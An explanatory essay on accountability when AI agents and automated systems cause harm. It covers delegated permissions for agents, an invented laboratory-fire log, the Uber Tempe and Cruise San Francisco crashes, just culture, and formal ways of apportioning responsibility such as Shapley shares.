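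In the laboratory, the project lead would log in, register the ordering agent and sign a token that allowed it to buy solvents until the end of the month. The supplier would check the signatures, the scope and the expiry date before accepting an order. Separate tokens for the person and the agent also address one of RoBridge's gaps, because the supplier can see that software placed the order on the lead's behalf.

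Under the law of agency, a principal may be bound by an act that a reasonable outsider thought the agent was authorised to perform, even if the principal never authorised it. A supplier that can check what the agent is actually authorised to do has less need to rely on appearances, which could prevent some legal disputes.

The scope is the hardest part to get right. People prefer to describe permissions in ordinary language, which software cannot enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate an instruction such as "use the project files but not the financial ones" into exact rules, which the person reviews and conventional software enforces. They acknowledge that the reviewer may miss a mistake, especially in a long set of rules. Asking for approval too often also leads to "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without reading the request, so a valid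 signature does not prove that the signer read what they approved.

#### When one agent passes work to another

In an example from South and colleagues, Alice, an agent that manages a project, needs figures from Bob, an accounting agent. Alice sends Bob the request and a description of what the user has allowed. Bob replies with its exact interpretation, such as permission to read two columns of one dataset. Either the user or Alice approves this, and the system logs it.

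If Alice approves Bob's interpretation, no person has seen it. The log still leads back to the user, but the user can answer only for giving Alice the permission and allowing her to pass it on. For anything dangerous or irreversible, a person should approve the second agent's interpretation as well.

Later proposals set firmer limits on the permissions agents can pass on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it has. It also describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent can keep working after one permission is withdrawn if it still has another, independent one. If two project leads share a furnace agent and one withdraws permission, the agent can keep working for the other. The log would then have to show whose permission each run used, or both leads could disown a bad run.

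*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking agents against the same record of authority that an organisation uses for its human staff. The check would cover the total as well as each transaction, so an agent limited to £500 an order and £2,000 a month could not place ten £450 orders at the same moment. *Provable Authority* also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a transaction. This signed authorisation is better evidence of what a person agreed to than a general permission to shop.

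### The laboratory fire in seven entries

An invented log shows how these records could work together. In this version of the fire, the project lead set a limit of 150 °C, but the reaction became dangerous at 120 °C.

| Entry | Time | Person or system | What happened | Earlier entries it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:12 | Technician | Tested the emergency stop, which failed, and requested a repair | None |
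| 2 | 5 March, 16:40 | Official with the maintenance budget | Postponed the repair and allowed night runs to continue | 1 |
| 3 | 9 March, 11:05 | Project lead | Allowed version 2.4 of the planner to propose runs up to 150 °C until 31 March, with the supplier's data sheet on screen | None |
| 4 | 14 March, 01:47 | Planner, version 2.4 | Proposed run 212 at 140 °C | 3 |
| 5 | 14 March, 01:52 | Night operator | Approved run 212 after two seconds on a screen that read "within limits" | 4 |
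| 6 | 14 March, 01:53 | Controller | Compared 140 °C with the limit of 150 °C and started the run | 3, 5 |
| 7 | 14 March, 02:31 | Controller | Recorded a temperature above 150 °C and sounded the alarm, with the emergency stop out of service | 2, 6 |

A real log would give each person's name. The investigator starts at entry 7 and works backwards. Entry 6 shows that the controller applied the limit correctly, so the investigator next asks who set it. Entry 3 leads to the project lead, who has to explain why the data sheet seemed to justify 150 °C. Entry 5 leads to the night operator, who has to explain a two-second approval. Entry 2 leads to the official who postponed the repair.

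If entry 3, the delegation record, were missing, entry 6 would still show a limit of 150 °C, but not who had chosen it or on what evidence. The log would connect only the night operator to the decision to start the run, and the operator could easily become a moral crumple zone.

Losing entry 2 would cause a similar problem for the technician, who would appear to be the last person who knew about the broken stop. The university could also have used entry 2 to prevent the fire, because it had that information nine days earlier. If the laboratory had required a working emergency stop for every night run, the controller could have blocked run 212.

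### Where the chain usually breaks

Sharing an account is the simplest way to lose track of who did what. If entry 5 had listed only "night shift", the investigator would have needed the staff rota, which might have been wrong if two colleagues had swapped shifts. Personal logins solve this only if they are quick. An operator who has to type a long password for each of 200 runs will probably leave one session open for everybody.

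Many logs record an approval without recording what the approver saw. In entry 5, the words "within limits" matter because the operator saw neither temperature. A laboratory could store a copy of the screen, or the data and software version needed to recreate it. A copy would also help when an operator honestly misremembers what was on the screen, as with the pilots who remembered readings that had never appeared.

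If the planner runs on a supplier's servers, only the supplier may know which version was in use at 01:47. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent did by itself. The laboratory could therefore be responsible under the contract for an action it cannot reconstruct. Before the first run, the sponsor should make the supplier agree to identify each version, keep its logs for a fixed time and hand them over after an incident.

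How long to keep records depends on how long a problem might take to emerge. The 30-day minimum for ships' logs may be enough after a collision, which people notice at once. It would have been too short for the A-Lab, whose team published its reanalysis of the X-ray patterns about two years after the original paper.

The hardest break to find is a duty that nobody had. The planner proposed a run below 150 °C, the controller confirmed that it was below that limit, and the operator's screen showed the same. The log therefore shows three successful checks against one wrong limit, and no sign that anyone was responsible for questioning it after the lead set it.

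*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) describes how such errors spread. Image-analysis software may misidentify a building, leading planners to overestimate its military value. Commanders then send forces to attack it, and civilians nearby die. Each person relied on the step before. Holland Michel argues that it would be unreasonable to hold any of them responsible for the original error if nobody could have detected it. The record of the attack may not include whoever chose to rely on the software.

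Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the degree to which people can be held accountable for such harm. It adapts "attack surface", the computer security term for how open a system is to hacking. Like exposure to hacking, accountability comes in degrees. A military should therefore ask whether a new tool makes it more or less likely that someone will answer for the harm it contributes to, rather than whether a weapon is autonomous. The question applies equally to a drone that fires by itself and to software that only suggests where to look.

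The accountability surface is a metaphor with no unit of measurement, and Holland Michel uses argument and examples, not data, to support the claim that automation tends to shrink it. More usefully, Holland Michel advises militaries to list the ways a tool and its users could fail before using it, and to ask of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" A laboratory that asked this about a wrong temperature limit would have noticed that nobody reviewed the lead's number.

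Holland Michel warns that adding points of human involvement can make it harder to work out who is responsible. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same difficulty in systems where several agents, tools and supervisors share the work. One remedy, from *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, is to record separately who initiated a change, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use. This works only if each entry corresponds to a different duty.

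### Understanding and surveillance

Even a perfect log can't show whether the person who approved a run understood it. Entry 5 suggests that the operator did not read the screen, but an approval after two minutes could follow careful thought or a conversation with a colleague. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that this gap widens as software agents produce more code than people can review, and that more automated checks can make it worse. It recommends making people responsible for batches or whole systems when they cannot understand every change. In the laboratory, the lead would then answer for how the planner performed over a month, with the log as evidence.

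*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes using records of an agent's steps to estimate how much each party contributed to a failure, and then calculating each party's share of responsibility. Such estimates could help an investigator decide where to look first. But the shares depend on how much weight people give to different aspects of responsibility, which can't be determined from a log. In the fire, the operator's approval and the lead's limit were both necessary to the run, but the lead's mistake was much more serious.

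Log entries also do little for accountability unless someone reads them and questions the people involved. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) looks for evidence of human responsibility in software projects. It uses Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person answers to a forum that can question them, and notes that its data contain nothing about the forum.

The opposite danger is that managers read the logs all the time. A log that shows an operator spent two seconds on a screen at 01:52 can also show how long the operator's breaks were and who works slowest. South and colleagues also warn that, in their own design, the company that handles the logins could follow an agent's activity across many services and build a profile of its user. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user and sharing fewer logs, though both make the system more complicated.

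Monitoring can also make the records misleading. If managers use screen times to rank staff, operators will learn to leave each screen open for 30 seconds, whether or not they read it. A laboratory can reduce both problems by storing names separately from the technical log and letting an investigator join the two only after an incident or for an agreed random check. It should tell operators in advance what it records, who may see the records and when it will delete them. Operators should also be able to see their own entries and add an explanation, such as "marked unchecked because the queue was too long", while they still remember the shift.

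## Who answered after two self-driving car crashes

Investigators could reconstruct two American self-driving car crashes almost second by second from records, but different people answered for each. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a court convicted the person in the driving seat. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and the company and its managers faced the consequences.

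### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

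| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in the rows below) | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Expected her to stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Switched between the same two predictions |
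| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

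Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the history of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators, who routinely met such pedestrians, had trained on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber's engineers could have foreseen an accident of this kind, even though nobody could have predicted that night's sequence of errors.

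Uber had also restricted emergency braking because false alarms might make the car brake violently. If a hazard called for hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. It then braked hard only if this would avoid the collision entirely. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because Uber's settings also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The 4.4 seconds that the software took to recognise an emergency after detecting Herzberg mattered more.

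The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had them switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group repeated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably.

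#### The operator

With both kinds of braking restricted, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez. Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted for five. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, though her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to it.

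The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had a clear view under working streetlights, three weeks of training, and a brake pedal that overrode the software immediately. By the five conditions for judging whether an operator can do a particular job, she had no capability gap at that moment.

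Staying attentive for a whole shift was harder. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the system in control, and people watch a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", its term for poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency makes such lapses likely, but it does not excuse her for using a phone when she knew the rules forbade it.

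#### The company and the state

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the change to run more cars. Having one person per car also removed the person most likely to notice that the driver was looking at a phone.

Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber's managers should have seen from this that the problem went beyond one or two careless employees. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. The self-driving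 unit had no separate safety manager, and its head of operations did that job too, without experience in safety management.

Arizona did not require an application or a safety plan from Uber or other companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

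The NTSB's statement of probable cause focused mainly on Vasquez. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal vehicle safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, because they were the ones able to prevent a similar crash.

### Who faced punishment in Arizona

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, passed the case to Yavapai County because they had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she found the evidence too weak or thought the law did not reach the company. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

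Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. A conviction would have carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported.

On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

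Prosecutors charged nobody else. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. The company therefore paid without having to defend its decisions at a trial.

Vasquez is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash and broke a rule meant to prevent one. The greater unfairness is that no court questioned the people who removed the second operator, left the recordings unwatched, or switched off the Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it.

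### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath and treated the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

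Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials and journalists. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. It establishes who knew about the dragging and when:

| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issued a press statement that did not mention the dragging, which its authors did not yet know about |
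| 3:45 a.m. | A director warned on an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 staff attended a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discussed it and decided not to correct the press statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Six employees briefed the federal vehicle safety regulator without mentioning it |
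| Afternoon | Cruise sent the regulator a written report that left it out |

That regulator was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Before the briefing, Cruise's team prepared for questions about the dragging, which a deputy general counsel considered the "Biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the preparation. The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions. But the employee showing it had a poor internet connection at home, so the part with the dragging did not play, and nobody described it.

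Even with a perfect connection, regulators would have had to find the most important fact for themselves in a 45-second recording split into nine camera views. Cruise's employees called this letting the video "speak for itself", but accountability requires an explanation, and the employees in the meeting knew what they needed to explain.

A briefing for the San Francisco mayor's office went wrong in a different way. The vice president who took part said she had not known about the dragging, and the director who had discovered it was in the meeting but did not mention it. Sending a senior person to speak for an institution achieves little if nobody has told that person the facts.

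#### The people outside the car

Nobody was inside the robotaxi, but Cruise had a remote assistance team in Arizona. According to notes from an internal review, one member saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car's hood, and another saw the car already pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people, Cruise had begun large layoffs. One declined an interview, and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. This makes it hard to judge whether anyone could have stopped the car.

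One answer Cruise prepared for NHTSA was that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, later attributed the movement to the software's mistake about the side impact. The map also contributed, because it did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. If Cruise had relied on its first explanation, people could easily have suspected the remote staff.

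On the afternoon after the crash, the safety and engineering teams also asked whether to ground the robotaxi fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. That may have been a reasonable estimate, but the same software error could have affected any car in the fleet. Britain's new law would not make a nominated individual answer for the decision to keep the fleet running either.

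#### What Cruise and its managers faced

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when they met on 3 October. Cruise then paused its operations nationwide. It announced in a blog post that nine people, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams, had left in December because of its poor response. Vogt had also left, as had the chief product officer and the vice president of communications.

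Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. That conclusion has some support, since Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours of the briefing, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators.

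In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise left the dragging out of its 3 October report and did not correct this in a second report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a negotiated settlement, so it does not show what each employee intended. Still, it makes Quinn Emanuel's more favourable conclusion hard to accept for the written reports.

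Under the agreement, prosecutors put the case on hold for three years. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it each year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. They announced no charges against those employees.

NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to KSFO. The state utilities regulator settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Fortune (2024) had reported in January that the state penalty could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the permits probably mattered far more than the penalties.

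The criminal case concerned the false report, and no court decided whether anyone at Cruise was to blame for the car's behaviour. Most of the managers who lost their jobs never had to explain their decisions in public. Quinn Emanuel's report partly made up for this by naming executives and setting out what they knew. The NTSB did not name Uber's managers, so the public learned more about individual decisions at Cruise than at Uber.

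### Which outcome changed later practice

Uber changed its practices long before anyone charged Vasquez. It stopped testing the day after the crash and started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in each car, stopped disabling the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the one-second delay and set up a separate safety department. When a driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

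The conviction cannot have caused these changes. Fear of prosecution may have contributed, because Polk did not clear Uber until March 2019. But the NTSB was also investigating, and Uber had lost permission to test in Arizona and had commissioned its own outside review. The effects of these factors cannot be separated.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is useful evidence of how the software would handle that sequence of events, but not of how it would handle a different, unexpected one. Uber expected to finish introducing a full safety management system in 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to another company, Aurora.

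The best evidence of wider change comes from Pennsylvania. Members of a state task force told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. To test above 25 mph, companies had to use two people or give a single driver enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and all used two people. Arizona, where the crash happened, had not changed its requirements by November 2019.

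Vasquez's conviction may have made other safety drivers more careful, but there is no good evidence either way. It also came late, since the industry was already trying to do without safety drivers. When she pleaded guilty, Cruise had been charging passengers for driverless rides for a year.

At Cruise, too, most of the changes came before the criminal penalty. In November 2023, the month after the suspension, Cruise recalled its software to correct the error behind the dragging. By January 2024, it had created the post of chief safety officer and brought in managers from GM. The loss of the permits and the public criticism are therefore more likely to have caused these changes than the fine. Most of the evidence comes from Cruise, which had good reason to show regulators and prosecutors that it had reformed. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing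 competition, so the reforms were never tested for long in a large driverless service.

The prosecution of Cruise also depended on a rule made after the Tempe crash. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. If Cruise had not had a legal duty to file a complete account, prosecutors would have found it harder to treat its silence as an offence.

### Blame-free investigation and just culture

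Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". The agency does not decide anyone's rights or liabilities, and a court may not use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Its job is to prevent future accidents, so it needs people to talk and companies to hand over data. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were all formal parties to the Tempe investigation.

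Unlike the NTSB, a court has to decide who must pay when someone sues, and a criminal defendant is entitled to a decision about his or her own guilt. A finding that the whole system needed improvement would not give Herzberg's family or Vasquez such a decision. A court must also apply a standard of proof to a particular charge, whereas NTSB investigators can recommend that Uber restore the second operator without proving that removing one was a crime.

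The two processes overlap in practice because they share witnesses. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and the video showed her putting a phone in the console. She may have feared prosecution, or her memory may have been faulty after a terrible event. Either way, the investigators could not rely on her account, even though they were not trying to blame her.

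Supporters of just culture want to reduce the fear of punishment, which does most harm when only the person who made a mistake knows about it. Aviation therefore offers some protection. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their errors to a NASA programme. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

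In 2001, Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did so from punishment. Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase. Reports can alert an organisation to faults it would otherwise miss, but more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

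Uber asked its operators to report their own violations, but it made phone use a firing offence. An operator who had started picking up a phone out of boredom would have risked their job by reporting it. Yet that report would have been particularly valuable, because it would have warned Uber that one person could not stay alert alone.

One reply is that victims and the public are entitled to more than lessons learned, and people who take serious risks with others' lives should be held accountable. Just culture is largely compatible with this view because it does not excuse deliberate violations. Under such a system, Vasquez could reasonably have faced consequences for using her phone. The system would also have protected an operator who missed a pedestrian while looking at the tablet to record an event, as Uber required.

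Deciding which cases fall on which side of the line is harder. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line matters more than where it is. An employer has a reason to describe an accident as one worker's misconduct, and a prosecutor may know little about why people stop paying attention to automated systems. Uber's supervisors responded to phone use with retraining nine times and with dismissal nine times. A panel that included experienced operators and someone independent of the company could decide such cases more consistently, but it could not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

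Cruise was prosecuted over a false report, and honest mistakes can be protected without leniency towards people who hide information from a regulator. Managers can also lose information by dismissing people too soon. Besides the two remote assistants, Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview four contractors who had been at the scene, and some of the people it approached refused to talk after Cruise had laid them off. A company that wants to know what happened should interview its staff before deciding whom to keep.

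## How to divide responsibility among the layers

No court compared the safety driver's fault for the Tempe crash with Uber's. When several parties have failed, the usual first step in comparing their fault is to ask, for each failure, whether the harm would have happened without it.

### The but-for test

Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well for most accidents but goes wrong when two failures overlap. Suppose the laboratory fire happened as follows. The lead's temperature limit let a dangerous reaction start. An operator who checked the live temperature would have seen it climbing, but could have halted the reaction only with the emergency stop. Preventing the fire therefore required both a check and a working stop, and the laboratory had neither that night.

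The lead's mistake passes the test because a correct limit would have prevented the fire. The operator's missed check fails it because the stop button was broken, so the operator could not have stopped the fire by looking. The university's failure to provide a working button also fails the test, because nobody was watching to press it. The operator and the university each escape responsibility because of the other's failure. Under this test, a university could even improve its position by hiring careless operators, which can't be right.

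If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, so by the but-for test nobody caused the victory. The test that Porter and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because a cause need only be a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions. The wrong limit combined with either the missed check or the broken stop was enough for a fire, but none of the three was enough alone, so all three failures count as causes.

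Some lawyers would not count the broken stop as a cause of the fire. In 1928, an Alabama court considered an accident in which a rental company had rented out a car with defective brakes and the driver never tried to use them. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the sufficient-set test, thought that the driver's failure to brake had caused the accident and the defective brakes had not. Even on this view, the university would have to explain why the stop was broken.

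What people regard as normal also affects what they call a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of cause that allows for this. The effect is a reason for caution in the laboratory, because if a stop has been out of order for months, staff may come to regard the fault as normal and see the operator's lapse as the cause.

### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, but a voter in an 11–0 result seems less responsible for it than a voter in a 6–5 result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, published in 2004, proposed a measure that captures the difference. Take the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one, and call it *k*. The degree of responsibility is then

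1/(*k* + 1).

In the 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. Something that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

The laboratory fire depended directly on the lead's limit, so the limit has a degree of responsibility of 1. The missed check has a degree of 1/2 because one change, a working stop, would have made it decisive. The broken stop also has a degree of 1/2, because it would have been decisive if the operator had been watching.

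These figures add up to 2 because each measures how close a failure came to being decisive, not its share of a total. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the same measure to find weak points, since a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree of responsibility for its success. When the limit is right, the operator is watching and the stop works, the limit's degree of responsibility for a night without a fire is only 1/2. Once the stop is broken, that rises to 1, so on every night before the fire the laboratory was relying entirely on the lead having chosen the right limit.

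### The Shapley value

A court or an insurer often needs shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for calculating them in 1953, originally for dividing what a group of players gains by cooperating. Each party receives its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. For *n* parties, the share of party *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

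where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. Here *v* is 1 if the failures of a group are enough to cause the fire and 0 if they are not.

With three parties, it is easier to list the orders in which the failures can be added, one at a time, and note which failure in each order first makes the fire happen.

| Order in which the failures join | Failure that completes the cause |
|---|---|
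| Lead, operator, university | Operator |
| Lead, university, operator | University |
| Operator, lead, university | Lead |
| Operator, university, lead | Lead |
| University, lead, operator | Lead |
| University, operator, lead | Lead |

The lead completes the cause in four of the six orders, and the operator and the university in one each, so their shares of responsibility are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

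In a variant of this case that differs in one fact, either safeguard alone would have prevented the fire. A working emergency stop would have tripped by itself when the reaction overheated, and an operator who was watching could have switched off the heater by hand. The fire therefore needed all three failures. Whatever order they are added in, the last one completes the cause, and each failure comes last in two of the six possible orders.

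| | Lead | Operator | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevention took both safeguards** | | | |
| But-for cause? | Yes | No | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Either safeguard was enough** | | | |
| But-for cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The operator's share doubles in the laboratory with the better equipment, even though the operator did the same thing in both versions. This makes some sense, because a check that could on its own have prevented the fire mattered more. But the lead's share halves, although the lead's mistake was no less serious.

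The shares also depend on how many people the calculation includes. In the version where prevention required both safeguards, suppose two university officials neglected the stop and either could have had it repaired. With four parties there are 24 orders, and the shares are 7/12 for the lead, 1/4 for the operator and 1/12 for each official. The operator's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4 only because the university made two people responsible for repairing the stop. An institution could exploit this, so an investigator who used Shapley shares would have to settle who counts as a party before calculating them.

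### What the numbers leave out

Both measures assume that everyone knew the facts. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

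The calculation can use what people actually believed or what they ought to have known. Suppose the lead thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the limit was too high, and a 10 per cent chance that the check or the stop would fail. The lead's degree of blame is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002. If a competent chemist would have looked up the reaction and known for certain that the limit was too high, the figure is 0.10, fifty times as large. People in a real inquiry would argue mostly about which standard to use, and the formula can't settle that.

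The measure also does not account for duty. A cleaner who walked past the apparatus that night without reading the display could have raised the alarm just as the operator could. If the model includes the cleaner, the measure assigns each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The operator is clearly more responsible, but only because watching the temperature was the operator's job.

The measures also do not account for one party's power over another. If the lead had given the operator far more runs than anyone could check, the missed check would count as the lead's failure, and the operator would be left out of the calculation. The lead's two failures would be enough to cause the fire by themselves, so the lead's Shapley share would be 1 and the university's 0, even though the stop was still broken. If the university had set the workload instead, it would share responsibility equally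 with the lead. An investigator who did not ask who set the workload would assign the operator 1/6 in both cases.

The figures also don't reflect how much work prevention would have taken. The lead could have checked the limit in an afternoon, while an operator might have had to stay at the screen all night.

Finally, Shapley shares always add up to the whole outcome, even when nobody deserves blame. In "Responsibility Voids" (2011), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examined committee decisions for which no member can be held morally responsible. In later work, they held a person responsible only if that person acted as an agent, contributed causally and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. The but-for test would create a void in the 11–0 vote by finding that nobody was a cause, but the sufficient-set test removes it.

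Other voids do not depend on the choice of test. Suppose the lead had relied on a respected supplier's data that turned out to be wrong, the operator had left to deal with a real alarm next door, and the stop had passed a check that afternoon and failed an hour later. The shares would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They help an investigator find out whose conduct mattered to the outcome, but the investigator still has to ask whether each person could reasonably have done better.

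### Teams of people and AI

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems made up of several AI agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step whose correction would have let the task succeed. The best automated method the researchers tried identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better.

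However, the definition of the decisive step is a but-for test, so it has the same weakness, which a more accurate model would not fix. In the laboratory case, the test would identify the lead's limit but miss the other two failures, because correcting either of them alone would not have prevented the fire.

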